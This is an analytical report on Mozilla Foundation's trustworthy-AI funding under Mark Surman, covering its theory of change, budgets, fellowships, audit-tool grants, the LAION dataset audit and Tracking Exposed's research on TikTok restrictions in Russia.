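# Mozilla's grants, fellowships and investments in trustworthy AI under Mark Surman

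## What did Mozilla mean by trustworthy AI, and how did it organise the money?

The Mozilla Foundation is a US nonprofit, founded in 2003, that looks after the Mozilla project and owns the company that makes the Firefox web browser. In 2019 it turned most of its grants, fellowships and campaigns towards what it calls trustworthy AI. Much of the work it has funded since then is on AI accountability, which means finding out what AI systems do to people and making those who build or use them answer for it. Some recipients carry out AI audits, which are structured tests of an AI system against a stated standard. Others teach, write software or advise civil society groups. Mozilla hoped the individual grants would add up to field-building, the funding of people, tools, training and meeting places until a new area of work can sustain itself.

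### The Foundation, Firefox and Mark Surman

The Foundation's main subsidiary, the Mozilla Corporation, makes Firefox and earns most of its money from search engines, mainly Google, that pay to be the browser's default. It pays part of that income to the Foundation as royalties. In *Financing an Open Internet*, Muhlheim and Plohman, Mozilla's finance and operating chiefs, put royalties from the Corporation and its sister companies at $18.6 million for 2023, more than twice the $7.8 million that came from the public, other foundations and governments. Relying on this income is slightly awkward for a critic of large technology companies, but it also spares the Foundation from depending on other donors' preferences.

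The royalties are a small share of Firefox's income. Mozilla's *Investing in a rebel alliance*, part of its annual report for 2025, gives Firefox-related income of $658.5 million for 2024 and reserves of about $1.4 billion across all the Mozilla organisations. These organisations now include MZLA, which makes the Thunderbird email program; Mozilla.ai, a startup for open source AI; and Mozilla Ventures, an impact venture fund that buys shares in young companies, seeking both a financial return and a social benefit. Common Voice, Mozilla's open collection of recorded speech, began in 2017, before Mozilla turned to AI.

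Mark Surman, a Canadian open-internet activist, became the Foundation's executive director in 2008 and also became its president in 2022. In 2024 he handed the role of executive director to Nabiha Syed, a media lawyer who had run The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom that investigates technology companies. Surman stayed on as president and board member.

Surman worked mainly on strategy and persuasion in the AI programme. He wrote the 2020 paper "Creating Trustworthy AI" with the researcher Rebecca Ricks, argued for it in public and worked with other funders. J. Bob Alotta, who headed global programmes from 2020, and Hanan Elmasu, who directed the Fellowships and Awards programme, were responsible for the grants. Elmasu's team ran the fellowships and most grants until 2024. Any influence Surman had on a particular award therefore probably came through the overall direction and the budget.

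### What the term covers

In November 2018, staff recommended to the board that the Foundation focus on "better machine decision making", according to Mozilla's public wiki, and only later settled on the term "trustworthy AI". They spent 2019 consulting experts, reading the literature and running trial campaigns about the AI behind Facebook and YouTube. Mozilla released a draft of the paper for comment in May 2020 and the final version in December. In Mozilla's launch post, Surman called it "more like an action plan" than traditional research, which is a fair description and relevant to judging its evidence.

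The Mozilla Foundation took the phrase "trustworthy AI" from the European Union's High Level Expert Group on AI. It defines trustworthy AI as AI that is "demonstrably worthy of trust", judged by accountability, agency (people's control over the technology they use) and individual and collective well-being. It uses "AI" very broadly, to include simple algorithms and automation as well as machine learning. The word "demonstrably" suggests a test, but the definition includes no standard for passing it and doesn't specify who must demonstrate that a system is trustworthy, so a company that sells hiring software and an activist who opposes it could both cite the definition in their favour.

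Mozilla also limited the programme to consumer technology: social media, search, ride-hailing, smart devices, online shops, and the algorithms that screen borrowers and job applicants. It left government surveillance, police face recognition and autonomous weapons mostly to groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union and Amnesty International. It reasoned that companies often get consumers used to a technology before governments adopt it, so pressure on the consumer version should also influence government use. This argument is plausible for face recognition but less so for weapons.

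Within this scope Mozilla Foundation's *Trustworthy AI White Paper* (2020) sets out the harms:

- a handful of companies that alone have the resources to build AI
- invasive collection and sharing of personal data
- bias and discrimination, worst for groups already at a disadvantage
- opaque systems that nobody can hold to account
- an industry habit of releasing products before questioning the assumptions in them
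- exploitation of workers and damage to the environment
- attacks by people who exploit AI systems

Mozilla's 2020 paper does not mention loss of control over advanced AI, in the sense of a capable system acting against the wishes of the people who run it. Its entry on "safety and security" concerns human attackers. The omission was ordinary for a paper about consumer technology in 2020, but by 2024 Mozilla had taken a position on the issue. In *Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI*, an update to the paper, Surman, Bdeir and colleagues placed Mozilla among the "AI realists", between people who want no restrictions and people who see an existential threat. They gave priority to present harms such as bias, discrimination and job loss, but also claimed that openness and transparency would mitigate "both everyday and catastrophic risks". They argued that criminals can abuse closed models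 too, and that outsiders can only scrutinise what they can see.

This is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks secrecy makes AI safe, but it does not address the worry about control. If the danger is what a very capable system might do once it is running, outside inspection may help detect the problem, but a system that has been openly released cannot be recalled. The Mozilla programmes are best read as work on accountability for harms that people and companies cause with AI, rather than as funding for research on controlling advanced systems.

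### The theory of change

A theory of change is a funder's written account of how its spending is meant to lead to the results it wants. Mozilla's works backwards from a distant goal. Mozilla Foundation's *Introduction to the Theory of Change* describes that goal as a world of AI in which "consumer technology enriches the lives of human beings". The first of its two principles, agency, is meant to prevent harm by having designers build in privacy, transparency and personal control from the start. The second, accountability, is meant to deal with harm that still occurs by making companies answer for AI that discriminates, abuses data or makes people unsafe.

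From this, Mozilla derived four medium-term outcomes and a way to pursue each. Surman and colleagues revisited all four in 2024.

| Lever | Outcome sought in 2020 | Mozilla's own assessment in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry practice | People who build AI increasingly use trustworthy AI guidelines and technologies | Big companies and the startups they back dominate, with opaque, centralised models |
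| New products | Early adopters increasingly embrace trustworthy products and services | Dozens of startups and research projects offer alternatives, but these are not yet mainstream |
| Consumer demand | Consumers choose trustworthy products, and demand them where none exist | People pay more attention to AI but still lack real choices |
| Regulation | Authorities use new and existing laws to make AI more trustworthy | Governments are making progress amid conflicting advice, much of it from industry |

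Mozilla bases its case for pulling all four levers at once on the history of web browsers. By its account, in the early 2000s regulators restrained Microsoft's use of Windows to spread Internet Explorer, open source developers built Firefox, web developers adopted common standards, and users moved to better browsers. Mozilla argues that no single change would have been enough.

The browser is a real precedent, but it fits AI less well than Mozilla suggests. Volunteers and a small staff could write a competitive browser, whereas the first harm on Mozilla's list is that only a few giants can afford to build AI. If that is right, building a competitive product, the step that mattered most for the browser, is the hardest to repeat. Consumer demand also has little influence in some areas the programme covers. People who apply for a job or a loan do not choose the algorithm that scores their application,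 and cannot switch to a fairer one. In such cases improvement depends almost entirely on accountability, which helps to explain why audits and outside investigations matter so much in the programme.

The outcomes have no numbers or dates, and Mozilla stressed that many other organisations would have to share the work. That claim is modest and probably true, but it means that progress or failure on a lever would not be enough to show whether Mozilla's money had made a difference.

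In the 2024 update, Surman and colleagues wrote that they had "come to believe" that open source methods and broad market access were key to agency and accountability. The concentration of power, which had been one harm among several in 2020, was now close to being the explanation for the others.

### How Mozilla said it gave money

In *Trustworthy AI Funding Principles*, Alotta, Byrd and colleagues (2023) drew ten lessons for other funders from the first years of AI grants. Several are statements of outlook, and four directly concern who gets money and on what terms.

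Mozilla came close to making openness a condition of funding. Mehan Jayasuriya, a senior programme officer, said that Mozilla looks for a commitment to openness in everything it funds, and the authors urged other funders to encourage or require open source licences. They allowed for exceptions of a sort. Te Hiku Media, a small Māori radio station in New Zealand and a Mozilla grantee, holds a large collection of recorded Māori speech and wrote a licence that opens the data only to projects that benefit Māori people. That restriction would be a defect under a strict open source rule, but Mozilla presented it as a better idea of openness because it protects the community the data came from.

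Alotta and colleagues told funders to accept that many projects in a new field will fail, because a failed project can still leave behind lessons or reusable code. This is sensible advice, but all the projects they describe are successes or works in progress. They show that Mozilla tolerates failure, but don't say which projects failed or how often.

The paper also called for general operating support, which recipients can spend on whatever they need. It argued that funders like new projects, while staff, security and the upkeep of old code are underfunded. Its example is the Numun Fund, which supports feminist technology groups and received this kind of grant from Mozilla.

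The last of the four is about geography. Lisa Gutermuth, a programme officer, said money normally goes to Silicon Valley projects and "maybe a few others around the U.S. and Europe". Mozilla wanted to counter this, and from 2021 its Africa Innovation Mradi funded projects in eastern and southern Africa. A related principle was that the people who live with a technology have expertise about it. This led Mozilla to use embedded fellows, whom it pays to work inside a host organisation, usually a civil society group.

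### Reconciling the sums

Published figures for Mozilla's spending on this work range from about $3 million a year to $26 million, because they count different things.

The best-known figure, $20 million a year, covered more than grants. Surman used it in 2020 for all of the Foundation's "movement building", and Alotta and colleagues used it in 2023 for philanthropy and advocacy together. The tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Mozilla Foundation* show total expenses, including salaries, of $21.9 million in 2019 and $18.2 million in 2020, so $20 million was then roughly the cost of the entire Foundation. Expenses rose to $39.8 million in 2023. Muhlheim and Plohman assign $26 million of that year's spending to programmes: $17.2 million for fellows, grantees and other "leadership development", $6.2 million for campaigns and the annual Mozilla Festival, and $2.6 million for research and publicity.

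Awards come to only about a sixth of the $20 million a year. Mozilla Foundation's *What We Fund*, a page from 2025, gives a total of just over $33 million since 2015, or between $3 million and $4 million a year. The Foundation's expenses over the ten years to 2024 were about $259 million, so awards made up roughly an eighth of its spending. The rest paid for staff (about a third of expenses in 2023), campaigns, research, events and administration. Some of that spending also helped award recipients, through mentoring and meetings.

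Even with a generous allowance for staff and events, $17.2 million for fellows and grantees in a single year is hard to reconcile with an annual average of little more than $3 million in awards. Awards may have grown steeply, or the smaller total may leave out some fellows' pay, but neither source breaks down its figure in enough detail to tell.

### Other people's money

Part of the budget came from other foundations. Grantable's *Mozilla Foundation*, a profile compiled from tax filings, lists $16.7 million in grants to Mozilla between 2018 and 2025. The Ford Foundation gave the most, $6.8 million, followed by the Gates Foundation with $3.3 million, the Mellon Foundation with $2.4 million and Omidyar Network with $1.9 million. These sums cover all of the Foundation's work. Ford also ran the Tech + Society fellowships jointly with Mozilla, and in 2022 the two published studies on climate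 justice and digital rights with the funders' network Ariadne.

Mozilla also helped set up pooled funds. It developed the European AI Fund with partner foundations in 2020, and Surman co-chaired the steering committee. It took part in Netgain, a group of funders interested in technology and the public good. In October 2025 the Foundation was one of ten funders that launched Humanity AI, a coalition that jointly pledged $500 million over five years. That total doesn't show how much Mozilla itself will give.

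### The cuts of 2024

On 30 October 2024 Syed told staff by email that the Foundation was closing its advocacy and global programmes divisions. The news became public on 5 November. Mozilla's spokesman, Brandon Borrman, would not say how many jobs were cut, but told Darmody (2024), in *Mozilla Foundation lays off 30pc of staff in division restructure*, that the layoffs affected about 30% of the team. TechRadar's *Mozilla Foundation lays off 30% of staff, ends advocacy work* put the earlier headcount at up to 120, so at most about 36 people would have lost their jobs.

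Borrman said the purpose was greater "agility and impact". He denied that Mozilla had dropped advocacy, which he called "still a central tenet" of its work, and said the Foundation was revisiting its approach, as Engadget's *Mozilla Foundation cuts 30 percent of its staff* (2024) also reported. But the two closed divisions, led by Alotta and by Ashley Boyd, the head of advocacy, had together carried out most of the 2020 plan.

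Money was probably only part of the reason. The Foundation spent $4 million more than it received in 2024 but ended the year with net assets of $117.5 million. Muhlheim and Plohman did warn of pressure on the browser market and a possible loss of Firefox revenue, on which the royalties depend.

The fellowships continued in a reduced form. In 2025 Mozilla was still supporting a 2024 cohort of Tech + Society fellows and a 2025 cohort of Mozilla Fellows, and it planned to merge the two schemes. It put new grant programmes on hold and closed applications while it worked out a new strategy, but it kept the Mozilla Festival going. For 2026 Mozilla plans to spend about $650 million across all its organisations, with roughly a fifth for trustworthy and open source AI. The plan includes grants and fellowships again, but they share that fifth with AI products and investments in startups.

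## What did the fellowships pay for, and what did the fellows produce?

A Mozilla fellowship gives one person a stipend, usually for about a year, to work on a problem that the fellow or a host organisation has chosen. There have been over 200 fellows so far, according to Mozilla Foundation's public page for the programme, *Supporting tech's next leaders*. Mozilla has changed the purpose of the fellowships several times, and most of the fellows who worked on AI joined late in that series of changes.

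### Three kinds of fellowship

Ayana Byrd and Kenrya Rankin's history of the programme, which Mozilla Foundation published in 2021, describes three models of fellowship. In the oldest, the embedded fellowship, which dates from 2011, technologists lent their skills to a host organisation and learned how advocacy works. From 2015, Mozilla and the Ford Foundation ran one such scheme, the Open Web Fellows, which placed technologists in groups such as Amnesty International and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). *Open Web Fellows*, Mozilla's report on the first year, traced many policy disputes to "a conspicuous lack of Internet savvy among policymakers".

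By 2017 Mozilla had shifted its emphasis to individuals. It looked for people with expertise and big ideas, funded their own projects and tried to raise their public profile. Through one branch, the Tech Policy Fellows, it aimed to recruit people who had left the US government at the end of the Obama administration. The next year it announced a cohort of 25 fellows, some embedded and some independent, on terms of 10 to 12 months (Mozilla, 2018).

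Staff told Byrd and Rankin that the individual fellowships attracted strong applicants, but the programme lost track of its goal and became "a bit agnostic" about the fields it worked in. Many independent fellows were researchers rather than organisers, and without a host they had nobody in particular waiting to use their work.

Mozilla's third model gave experienced people a programme to lead. A senior fellow advises Mozilla on a field, shapes its funding there and helps choose less experienced fellows or grantees. Kathy Pham did this for the grants to university computing courses. The arrangement makes Mozilla more likely to use a fellow's work, but it also leaves the senior fellow somewhere between a grantee and a temporary member of staff.

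### The evaluation of 2021

In November 2020 Mozilla hired Simply Secure, a nonprofit design group since renamed Superbloom, to evaluate its fellowships and awards from the start of 2016 to mid-2020. The group read internal documents, gathered 84 responses to three surveys and held 47 anonymous interviews with fellows, award recipients, staff, funders and others in the field. Byrd and Rankin joined in the summer of 2021 to write a separate account of the programme's impact, according to the reading guide that Mozilla Foundation published with the results that October.

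The evaluators came from outside Mozilla but had ties to it. Superbloom had already worked with Mozilla on two projects, and its executive director had mentored a Mozilla fellow in 2016. The Ford Foundation, which had co-funded fellowships, also paid for the evaluation. The findings are still fairly critical. Evaluators with these ties had little reason to exaggerate faults, so their criticisms probably deserve more trust than their praise.

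In the evaluation's *Executive Summary* (2021), Byrd and Rankin sort the results into three levels. Individual impact means recipients advanced their careers or could give more energy to their subject. Organisational impact means an organisation changed its strategy after hosting a fellow. Movement impact means that a project changed how people understood an issue, brought in more philanthropic money or otherwise helped the wider cause.

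The best evidence is about the fellows' later careers. Terah Lyons, a policy fellow in 2017, went on to run the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and civil society groups together. Amba Kak, also a 2017 fellow, became director of global policy at the AI Now research institute, and Sarah Aoun, a 2018 fellow, became chief technology officer of the Open Technology Fund. Fellows also told Superbloom that the main benefits included the other members of their cohort and the contacts they made at Mozilla's events. But Mozilla picked people who were already promising, so it's hard to tell how much the fellowship added without comparing them with similar applicants it turned down.

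The impact account on Mozilla Foundation's website gives two main examples of changes in organisations. Amnesty International created a technology division after hosting the fellow Tim Sammut, and the Ford Foundation set up its own technology fellowship. Both examples are plausible, but Sammut's fellowship was in 2015, a year before the period the evaluation was meant to cover, and the Ford Foundation paid for the evaluation.

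The criticisms mostly concern how Mozilla ran the programme. Mozilla went through three strategies during the period, and people inside and outside the organisation described a lack of consistent direction. Some staff said that for many years the only internal measure of success appeared to be having more fellows each year, regardless of what those fellows changed. Fellows found the terms too short for their aims, and those without help in planning a next job could face a "cliff" when the money stopped. Superbloom added that few funders offered follow-on support and that companies paid better than civil society, so the expertise Mozilla had paid for could easily end up in industry.

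Some recipients, especially in the Global South, found the operations and culture too centred on the United States. Embedded fellows and their hosts clashed when nobody had defined the fellow's role. Mozilla had also collected data on its recipients too inconsistently to use it easily. This weakens the favourable findings too, because without better data they rest largely on interviews and selected examples.

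### The claim about 22,000 convictions

Paola Villarreal, a self-taught systems engineer, spent a 2015 fellowship with the ACLU in Boston. According to the account Mozilla Foundation published, the ACLU had data on the over-policing of Black and Latino neighbourhoods but no way to show it visually in court. Villarreal built a map of the arrests, which the ACLU used in a successful lawsuit against the Boston police. As a result, Byrd and Rankin wrote, lawyers were able to "commute the sentences of 22,000 people" who had been wrongly imprisoned across the United States.

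Byrd and Rankin name no case, court or date, and their account is inconsistent. They write of overturned convictions in one place and commuted sentences in another, although a commutation reduces the punishment and leaves the conviction standing. It is also unclear how a lawsuit against one city's police could have freed prisoners across the country.

The number is close to that of another well-known case, though. In 2017, in Bridgeman v. District Attorney for the Suffolk District, the highest court in Massachusetts dismissed more than 21,000 drug cases because Annie Dookhan, a chemist at a state laboratory, had tampered with evidence. The ACLU of Massachusetts helped bring the case. If Byrd and Rankin were referring to it, the convictions were dismissed because of a chemist's misconduct, not a map of policing, and all of them were in Massachusetts.

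Data analysis may well have helped the ACLU's lawyers handle so many defendants. If so, Villarreal was one contributor to a long legal campaign, which is creditable but a much smaller claim. It seems safest to accept that the fellowship gave the ACLU useful data tools, and to leave the 22,000 out of Mozilla's results.

### The Senior Fellows in Trustworthy AI

In the Mozilla Foundation post releasing the evaluation, Hanan Elmasu, who directed the programme, accepted that there were "operational gaps" and promised an alumni programme, more technical staff and continued support after the funding ended. Mozilla had paused most of its programmes during the evaluation and was already recruiting new senior fellows under different rules. It wrote the role's first job description, opened up the application process, tied the positions to its own goals for AI and let applicants propose their own timelines.

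These changes directly addressed the complaints about strategy and timing. On measurement, Elmasu said only that Mozilla needed better ways to capture effects that appear years after a grant.

In 2022 Mozilla Foundation introduced its first cohort of Senior Fellows in Trustworthy AI, six people on terms of up to two years. The cohort was meant to give the programme a clearer focus, but its projects varied widely. Abeba Birhane planned to audit the datasets used to train AI. Amber Sinha worked on regulation for transparency, Apryl Williams on racial bias in dating apps, and Bogdana Rakova on "computational contracts" that might give people clearer terms with technology companies. Lori Regattieri studied AI and climate justice, and Neema Iyer prepared guidance for groups that want to pool and govern data.

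Mozilla's own staff reviewed the senior fellowships in 2023, but the outside evaluation covers a period that ended two years before this cohort began. The fellows' publications are therefore better evidence of what Mozilla got for its money.

### Raji and the shortage of audit tools

Deborah Raji, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was already a senior fellow when the 2022 cohort arrived, and was piloting Mozilla's Open Source Audit Tooling project. AI auditors need tools to find out where a system is in use, collect evidence about its behaviour and measure what it does, and they often build these tools themselves. The project aimed to identify which tools exist, which ones auditors use and what is missing.

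Raji and Birhane published the main results with three colleagues in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed et al., 2024). They catalogued 390 tools and interviewed 35 practitioners from 24 organisations, including technology companies, universities, newsrooms, government agencies and campaign groups. They started with 148 tools mentioned in audit studies, news reports and similar sources, then searched for more in categories that seemed to have too few. They counted checklists and written guidance as tools, as well as software, and sorted the collection into seven stages of an audit.

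| Stage | What the tools help an auditor to do | Number of tools |
|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | Find systems to audit and the harms they may cause | 43 |
| Standards | Choose the principles or rules to judge a system by | 184 |
| Transparency infrastructure | Use controlled access that a system's operator provides | 12 |
| Data collection | Gather evidence without relying on that access | 42 |
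| Performance analysis | Measure and explain how the system behaves | 116 |
| Audit communication | Present the results to a wider audience | 2 |
| Advocacy | Organise action in response to the results | 13 |

Standards and performance analysis account for nearly three quarters of the entries. That share overstates how well equipped auditors are, because the standards group includes 75 statements of principle and similar documents, and only 8% of the group comes with code or data. There are only two communication tools, both for visualising datasets. *Technical AI Governance in Practice* (2025), a later summary of the work, reports over 400 tools in the catalogue and describes the same gaps.

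Tool counts are only a rough guide to need, since one reliable program for collecting data could be worth more than dozens of checklists. The searches were also in English and found mainly Western tools. The interviews are more informative. Access to data was among the most frequent complaints, and one auditor wished for "something to force people to give me their data". For-profit companies had built three quarters of the transparency tools, and auditors worried that these companies could restrict access or choose what to reveal. Those who collected data independently had to keep repairing their software when websites changed, and some feared legal action. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers studying its advertising with data donated by volunteers.

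Funders can achieve only so much by paying for tools, because software cannot oblige a company to disclose its data or fix a fault that an audit has exposed. Ojewale and colleagues recognised this and suggested compulsory disclosure and reporting rules as well as better tools. They also urged foundations to favour open source licences, which was already close to Mozilla's policy. By then Mozilla had also funded a cohort of audit-tool projects. In the companion paper *AI auditing* (2024), Birhane, Steed and colleagues described the practice of auditing as "muddled and imprecise" and set out to classify the kinds of audit and the people who carry them out.

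### Birhane's audit of training data

Birhane, a cognitive scientist at Trinity College Dublin, had meanwhile been doing the kind of audit that these tools are supposed to support. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) examined two public datasets of images and captions from the web. Developers had used datasets from the same family, known as LAION, to train the image generator Stable Diffusion.

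Through the fellowship, Mozilla probably paid for some of Birhane's time rather than for the whole study. Mozilla had announced that she would audit important datasets, and the paper lists the Mozilla Foundation as one of her two affiliations. The paper's acknowledgements mention only a US government grant to a co-author.

The team wanted to know whether a larger dataset also contains a higher proportion of hateful text. LAION-400M has about 400 million image-caption pairs and LAION-2B-en about two billion. The researchers took 100,000 captions from each of the 160 files that make up the two datasets, 16 million in total. They ran these through pysentimiento, an open source program that separately estimates the probability that a text is hateful, targeted at a particular group, or aggressive. A caption failed if any of the three scores was above 0.5. The "Hate Content Rate" was the percentage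 of captions that failed.

The rate was 0.298% of captions for the smaller dataset and 0.344% for the larger. The paper reports an increase of about 12%, which is cautious because it compares the top of the likely range for the smaller dataset with the bottom of the range for the larger. The central estimates differ by about 15%. The absolute difference is small, but it amounts to many captions in a dataset this large. Birhane and colleagues estimated that 7.9 to 8.6 million captions in the larger dataset would fail the test, while a projection from the smaller one would have given at most 7.1 million.

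They also checked the safety filter that LAION supplied, which judges only the images. Among the pairs it rated as safe, about 0.24% had captions that were probably hateful, and some inoffensive pictures came with text about sexual violence. They proposed filtering text and images together and publishing the raw scores, so that someone building a tool for children's stories could set a stricter limit than someone generating stock photos.

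The comparison shows fairly clearly that the larger dataset was worse on this measure, but it is weaker evidence that size was the cause. It covered only two datasets, and LAION had relaxed its test of whether a caption matched its image when it built the larger one. Birhane and colleagues acknowledged that this change might explain the result. The classifier is also rather imprecise. It gave a hate score of 0.90 to a caption claiming that President Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants, which many readers would consider a hostile political slogan rather than hate speech.

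This work was possible only because LAION made its data public, which the makers of several competing datasets did not do. Openness exposed LAION to criticism that its more secretive competitors avoided. That gives companies a reason to stay closed, which is awkward for a funder that wants more of them to be open.

### Geurkink, Shilongo and the policy fellowships

While on Mozilla's staff, Brandi Geurkink created YouTube Regrets, in which volunteers donated data about the videos YouTube recommended to them. Mozilla made her a Senior Fellow in Policy in 2022 to explore data donation as a method for activism and a source of evidence for policymakers. In January 2024, Mozilla Foundation announced that Geurkink would be the first executive director of the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which defends researchers' freedom to study technology companies independently.

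That appointment is probably the clearest case of a fellowship leading to a lasting role in AI accountability. A researcher facing legal threats from a platform may need an organisation's support more than another piece of software. But Geurkink was a senior manager at Mozilla before the fellowship, so Mozilla helped an established campaigner move between institutions and cannot take much credit for discovering her.

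Kristophina Shilongo, a fellow from Namibia, worked on AI policy in Africa. In August 2024 Shilongo wrote about an open letter to the African Union whose signatories offered to help policymakers spread the benefits of AI fairly and reduce its risks. The African Union's executive council had endorsed a continental AI strategy the month before. Shilongo presented the letter largely as a lesson in how African AI policy is made. Because the letter was an offer of help, it is hard to credit it with any particular part of the strategy.

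### The present fellowships

The staff cuts of 2024 closed the division that had run the senior fellowships, and Mozilla has since returned to its two earlier models. Under Mozilla Foundation's *2026 Mozilla Fellows Request for Nominations*, embedded fellows, who are meant to be rising technologists, receive $100,000, split into a $75,000 stipend and $25,000 for their project. Independent fellows, who need an established record, receive $125,000, including a $100,000 stipend. Mozilla planned to appoint up to ten people, so the awards would cost at most $1.25 million. Fellows own what they make but agree to release their code and non-confidential content under open licences.

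Each project has to fit into 12 months, which is half the maximum term of the 2022 senior fellows and close to the length that earlier fellows had found too short. Mozilla also offers coaching and contact with former fellows, which may make the "cliff" less steep, but neither provides an income.

The complaint about a US bias seems to have had more effect, at least on who receives the money. Of the eleven 2025 fellows on Mozilla's public page, only one is in the United States and eight are in Africa or Latin America. They include Shilongo and Thiane Neves Barros, a Brazilian researcher and activist who was also in the 2024 cohort of Mozilla Foundation's *Tech + Society Fellowship*, so not all of the 2025 fellows were newcomers. The page lists names and countries but not projects, so it doesn't show how many of the eleven work on AI.

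Mozilla was due to name the 2026 fellows in June. In July its public page still showed only the 2025 cohort, and in August the call for nominations still gave June as the announcement date. The call suggests that only a minority of the fellows will work on AI. Auditing AI systems is one of six suggested subjects, alongside privacy, climate justice, the rights of creators, community control of data and open internet infrastructure. The data category also covers small language models and personal AI systems.

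The requests from host organisations are even less focused on AI. Only one of the seven, Baraza Media Lab in Kenya, asked for a fellow to study the effects of AI, specifically on African journalism and storytelling. Instituto Fogo Cruzado in Brazil wanted help using AI, in the form of automated language processing, to track police violence and hold the police to account. The Unitary Foundation asked for someone to work on open source quantum computing. Mozilla has also joined that organisation as a supporting member, according to The Quantum Insider's *Mozilla Foundation Joins The Unitary Foundation to Further Open-Source Mission*. None of the seven hosts asked for an audit of an AI system, though independent fellows can still choose to do one.

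## What did the grants for audit tools and for computing courses produce?

Mozilla paid Raji to find out which tools AI auditors lacked, and it paid other people, through the separate Mozilla Technology Fund, to build some of them. Through another grant programme, the Responsible Computing Challenge, it paid colleges to teach computing students about the social effects of their work. The best of the tools led to investigations that a very large company had to answer. The courses reached far more people, but there is much less evidence about what they changed.

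### How the Technology Fund worked

Mozilla set up the fund in 2021 to support open source projects, with awards of up to $50,000 for about a year's work. Each cohort had one theme. The teams attended workshops and got advice from each other and from outside experts, including Mozilla's senior fellows.

MOSS, an earlier Mozilla scheme for open source software, had held recipients to strict milestones, much like a contract. The new fund was more flexible and invited teams to spend money on maintenance as well as new features. Maintenance matters for audit tools because they often stop working when a website changes. Jayasuriya (2024) reported in *2022 Impact Summary* that Fair EVA, which tests whether voice identification works equally well for different speakers, used part of its award to improve its code and write documentation.

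| Cohort | Theme | Projects | Total awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Bias and transparency in AI | 5 | Up to $250,000 |
| 2023 | Audit tools for AI systems | 8 | $400,000 |
| 2024 | AI and environmental justice | 10 | $500,000 |

*What's Ahead* (Jayasuriya, 2024) gives a total of "more than $1M" for the three years, which fits these sums, although Mozilla Foundation's public list includes only nine projects for 2024. The programme was small even by Mozilla's standards.

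Besides Fair EVA, the 2022 cohort included Algowritten, which looks for sexism in written text, and TheirTok, which shows what TikTok recommends to different kinds of user. Tracking Exposed, a small European nonprofit that investigates recommendation algorithms, was involved in the other two projects, MAKHNO, for monitoring what social media platforms take down, and the TikTok Observatory. Jayasuriya, who ran the cohort for Mozilla, judged it a success and wrote that four of the five teams (80%) reported gains in their own projects' sustainability, contributors and users.

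Raji and Birhane helped design the 2023 call, and the cohort was better focused. Half of its eight projects were ways of getting data without a company's cooperation, which addressed a frequent complaint in Raji's interviews. CrossOver, for example, places monitoring devices in volunteers' homes to record what Google News, YouTube and other services recommend. The team had tried this in Belgium and planned to add 14 devices in seven other countries with French-speaking populations. Gigbox collects data from people who work through apps such as Uber and DoorDash. The other four projects were for testing AI models or recording their risks. They included Zeno, from Carnegie Mellon University, and a set of open risk checklists built on a public database of AI incidents (Mozilla Foundation, 2023).

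In 2024 the fund moved somewhat away from accountability. Most of the listed projects use AI to study the environment, for instance to find methane leaks, illegal mining or polluted air. Only CodeCarbon and Zeus clearly measure the environmental effects of computing itself. The others may be very useful, but a funder could support them without any interest in holding AI companies to account.

### The TikTok Observatory

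Tracking Exposed originally wanted to study "shadow banning", where a platform hides certain posts without telling anyone. TikTok gave researchers no official way to collect data, and its main feed, the For You page, varies with each user's location and history. The team wrote software that runs automated browsers as ordinary users and records what TikTok sends to each. By connecting through different countries, the team could compare what TikTok made available in each.

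The Mozilla-backed funding came through on 21 February 2022, three days before Russia invaded Ukraine. The team set out to compare what Russian and Ukrainian users saw, but its searches from Russian internet addresses began to fail. In *TikTok content restriction in Russia*, Romano, Faddoul and colleagues (2022) report that the profiles of foreign accounts still loaded from inside Russia but had no videos. The affected accounts included those of the United Nations, the BBC, the ten most-followed people on TikTok and TikTok's own global account. The state broadcaster Russia Today was still visible.

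TikTok's servers were answering the requests and returning the profiles, so the block had to come from TikTok rather than a Russian network censor. This mattered because TikTok had announced only that it was suspending livestreams and new uploads in Russia, not that it was removing foreign videos.

The report's best-known number, that Russians lost about 95% of the content previously available to them, is weaker. The researchers did not measure it but inferred it from Russia's share of TikTok's audience, which is about 5%. This assumes that Russians post about as much per head as everyone else. The estimate also includes a vast number of videos that few Russians would have watched because of their language, so an ordinary Russian's feed probably changed much less. Euronews (2022) nevertheless reported the 95% as a finding, and so has Mozilla.

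For a second report, in April, the team counted posts that Russian accounts had made under a sample of war-related hashtags between 20 February and 5 April. Before TikTok announced its upload ban, 58% of these posts supported the war and 42% opposed it. Afterwards, 93.5% supported it. Uploads had continued until 25 March through a loophole and a lapse in the ban on TikTok's website, and Tracking Exposed's *Pro-war content dominates on TikTok in Russia* attributes the shift to this faulty enforcement.

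The faulty ban is probably only part of the explanation. Two days before TikTok announced it, Russia had introduced prison terms of up to 15 years for "fake news" about the army, which would have silenced many opponents of the war on any platform. Comparing posts from before and after early March can't separate the two causes. Marc Faddoul, the group's co-director, later overstated the change when he recalled in Mozilla Foundation's *One Year of Holding TikTok Accountable* that most posts before the ban had been against the war. The report's own figures show the reverse.

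The third report, in August, described some banned videos that were missing from an account's own page but appeared in the For You feed of a user who followed that account. Tracking Exposed's *Shadow-promotion* (2022) presents this as a new phenomenon in which the algorithm promotes content that is supposed to be banned. "Promotion" may be too strong, since the test user had just followed the account, and a gap in TikTok's filter might produce the same result. The videos included non-political material as well as state media.

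### What TikTok did about it

TikTok declined to comment for *TikTok's Black Box Obscures Its Role in Russia's War* (Simonite, 2022), a Wired article on the first findings. In April, TikTok admitted to The Washington Post that it had been hiding all foreign content from Russian users since 6 March, saying this was to protect users and employees from the new law. It confirmed the block again in an enforcement report at the end of June.

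By then six Republican senators had written to TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, about pro-war propaganda, as CTV News' *U.S. senators press TikTok on whether it allows Russian 'pro-war propaganda'* reported. Their letter of 17 June, published by the U.S. Senate (2022), names Tracking Exposed and cites its figures.

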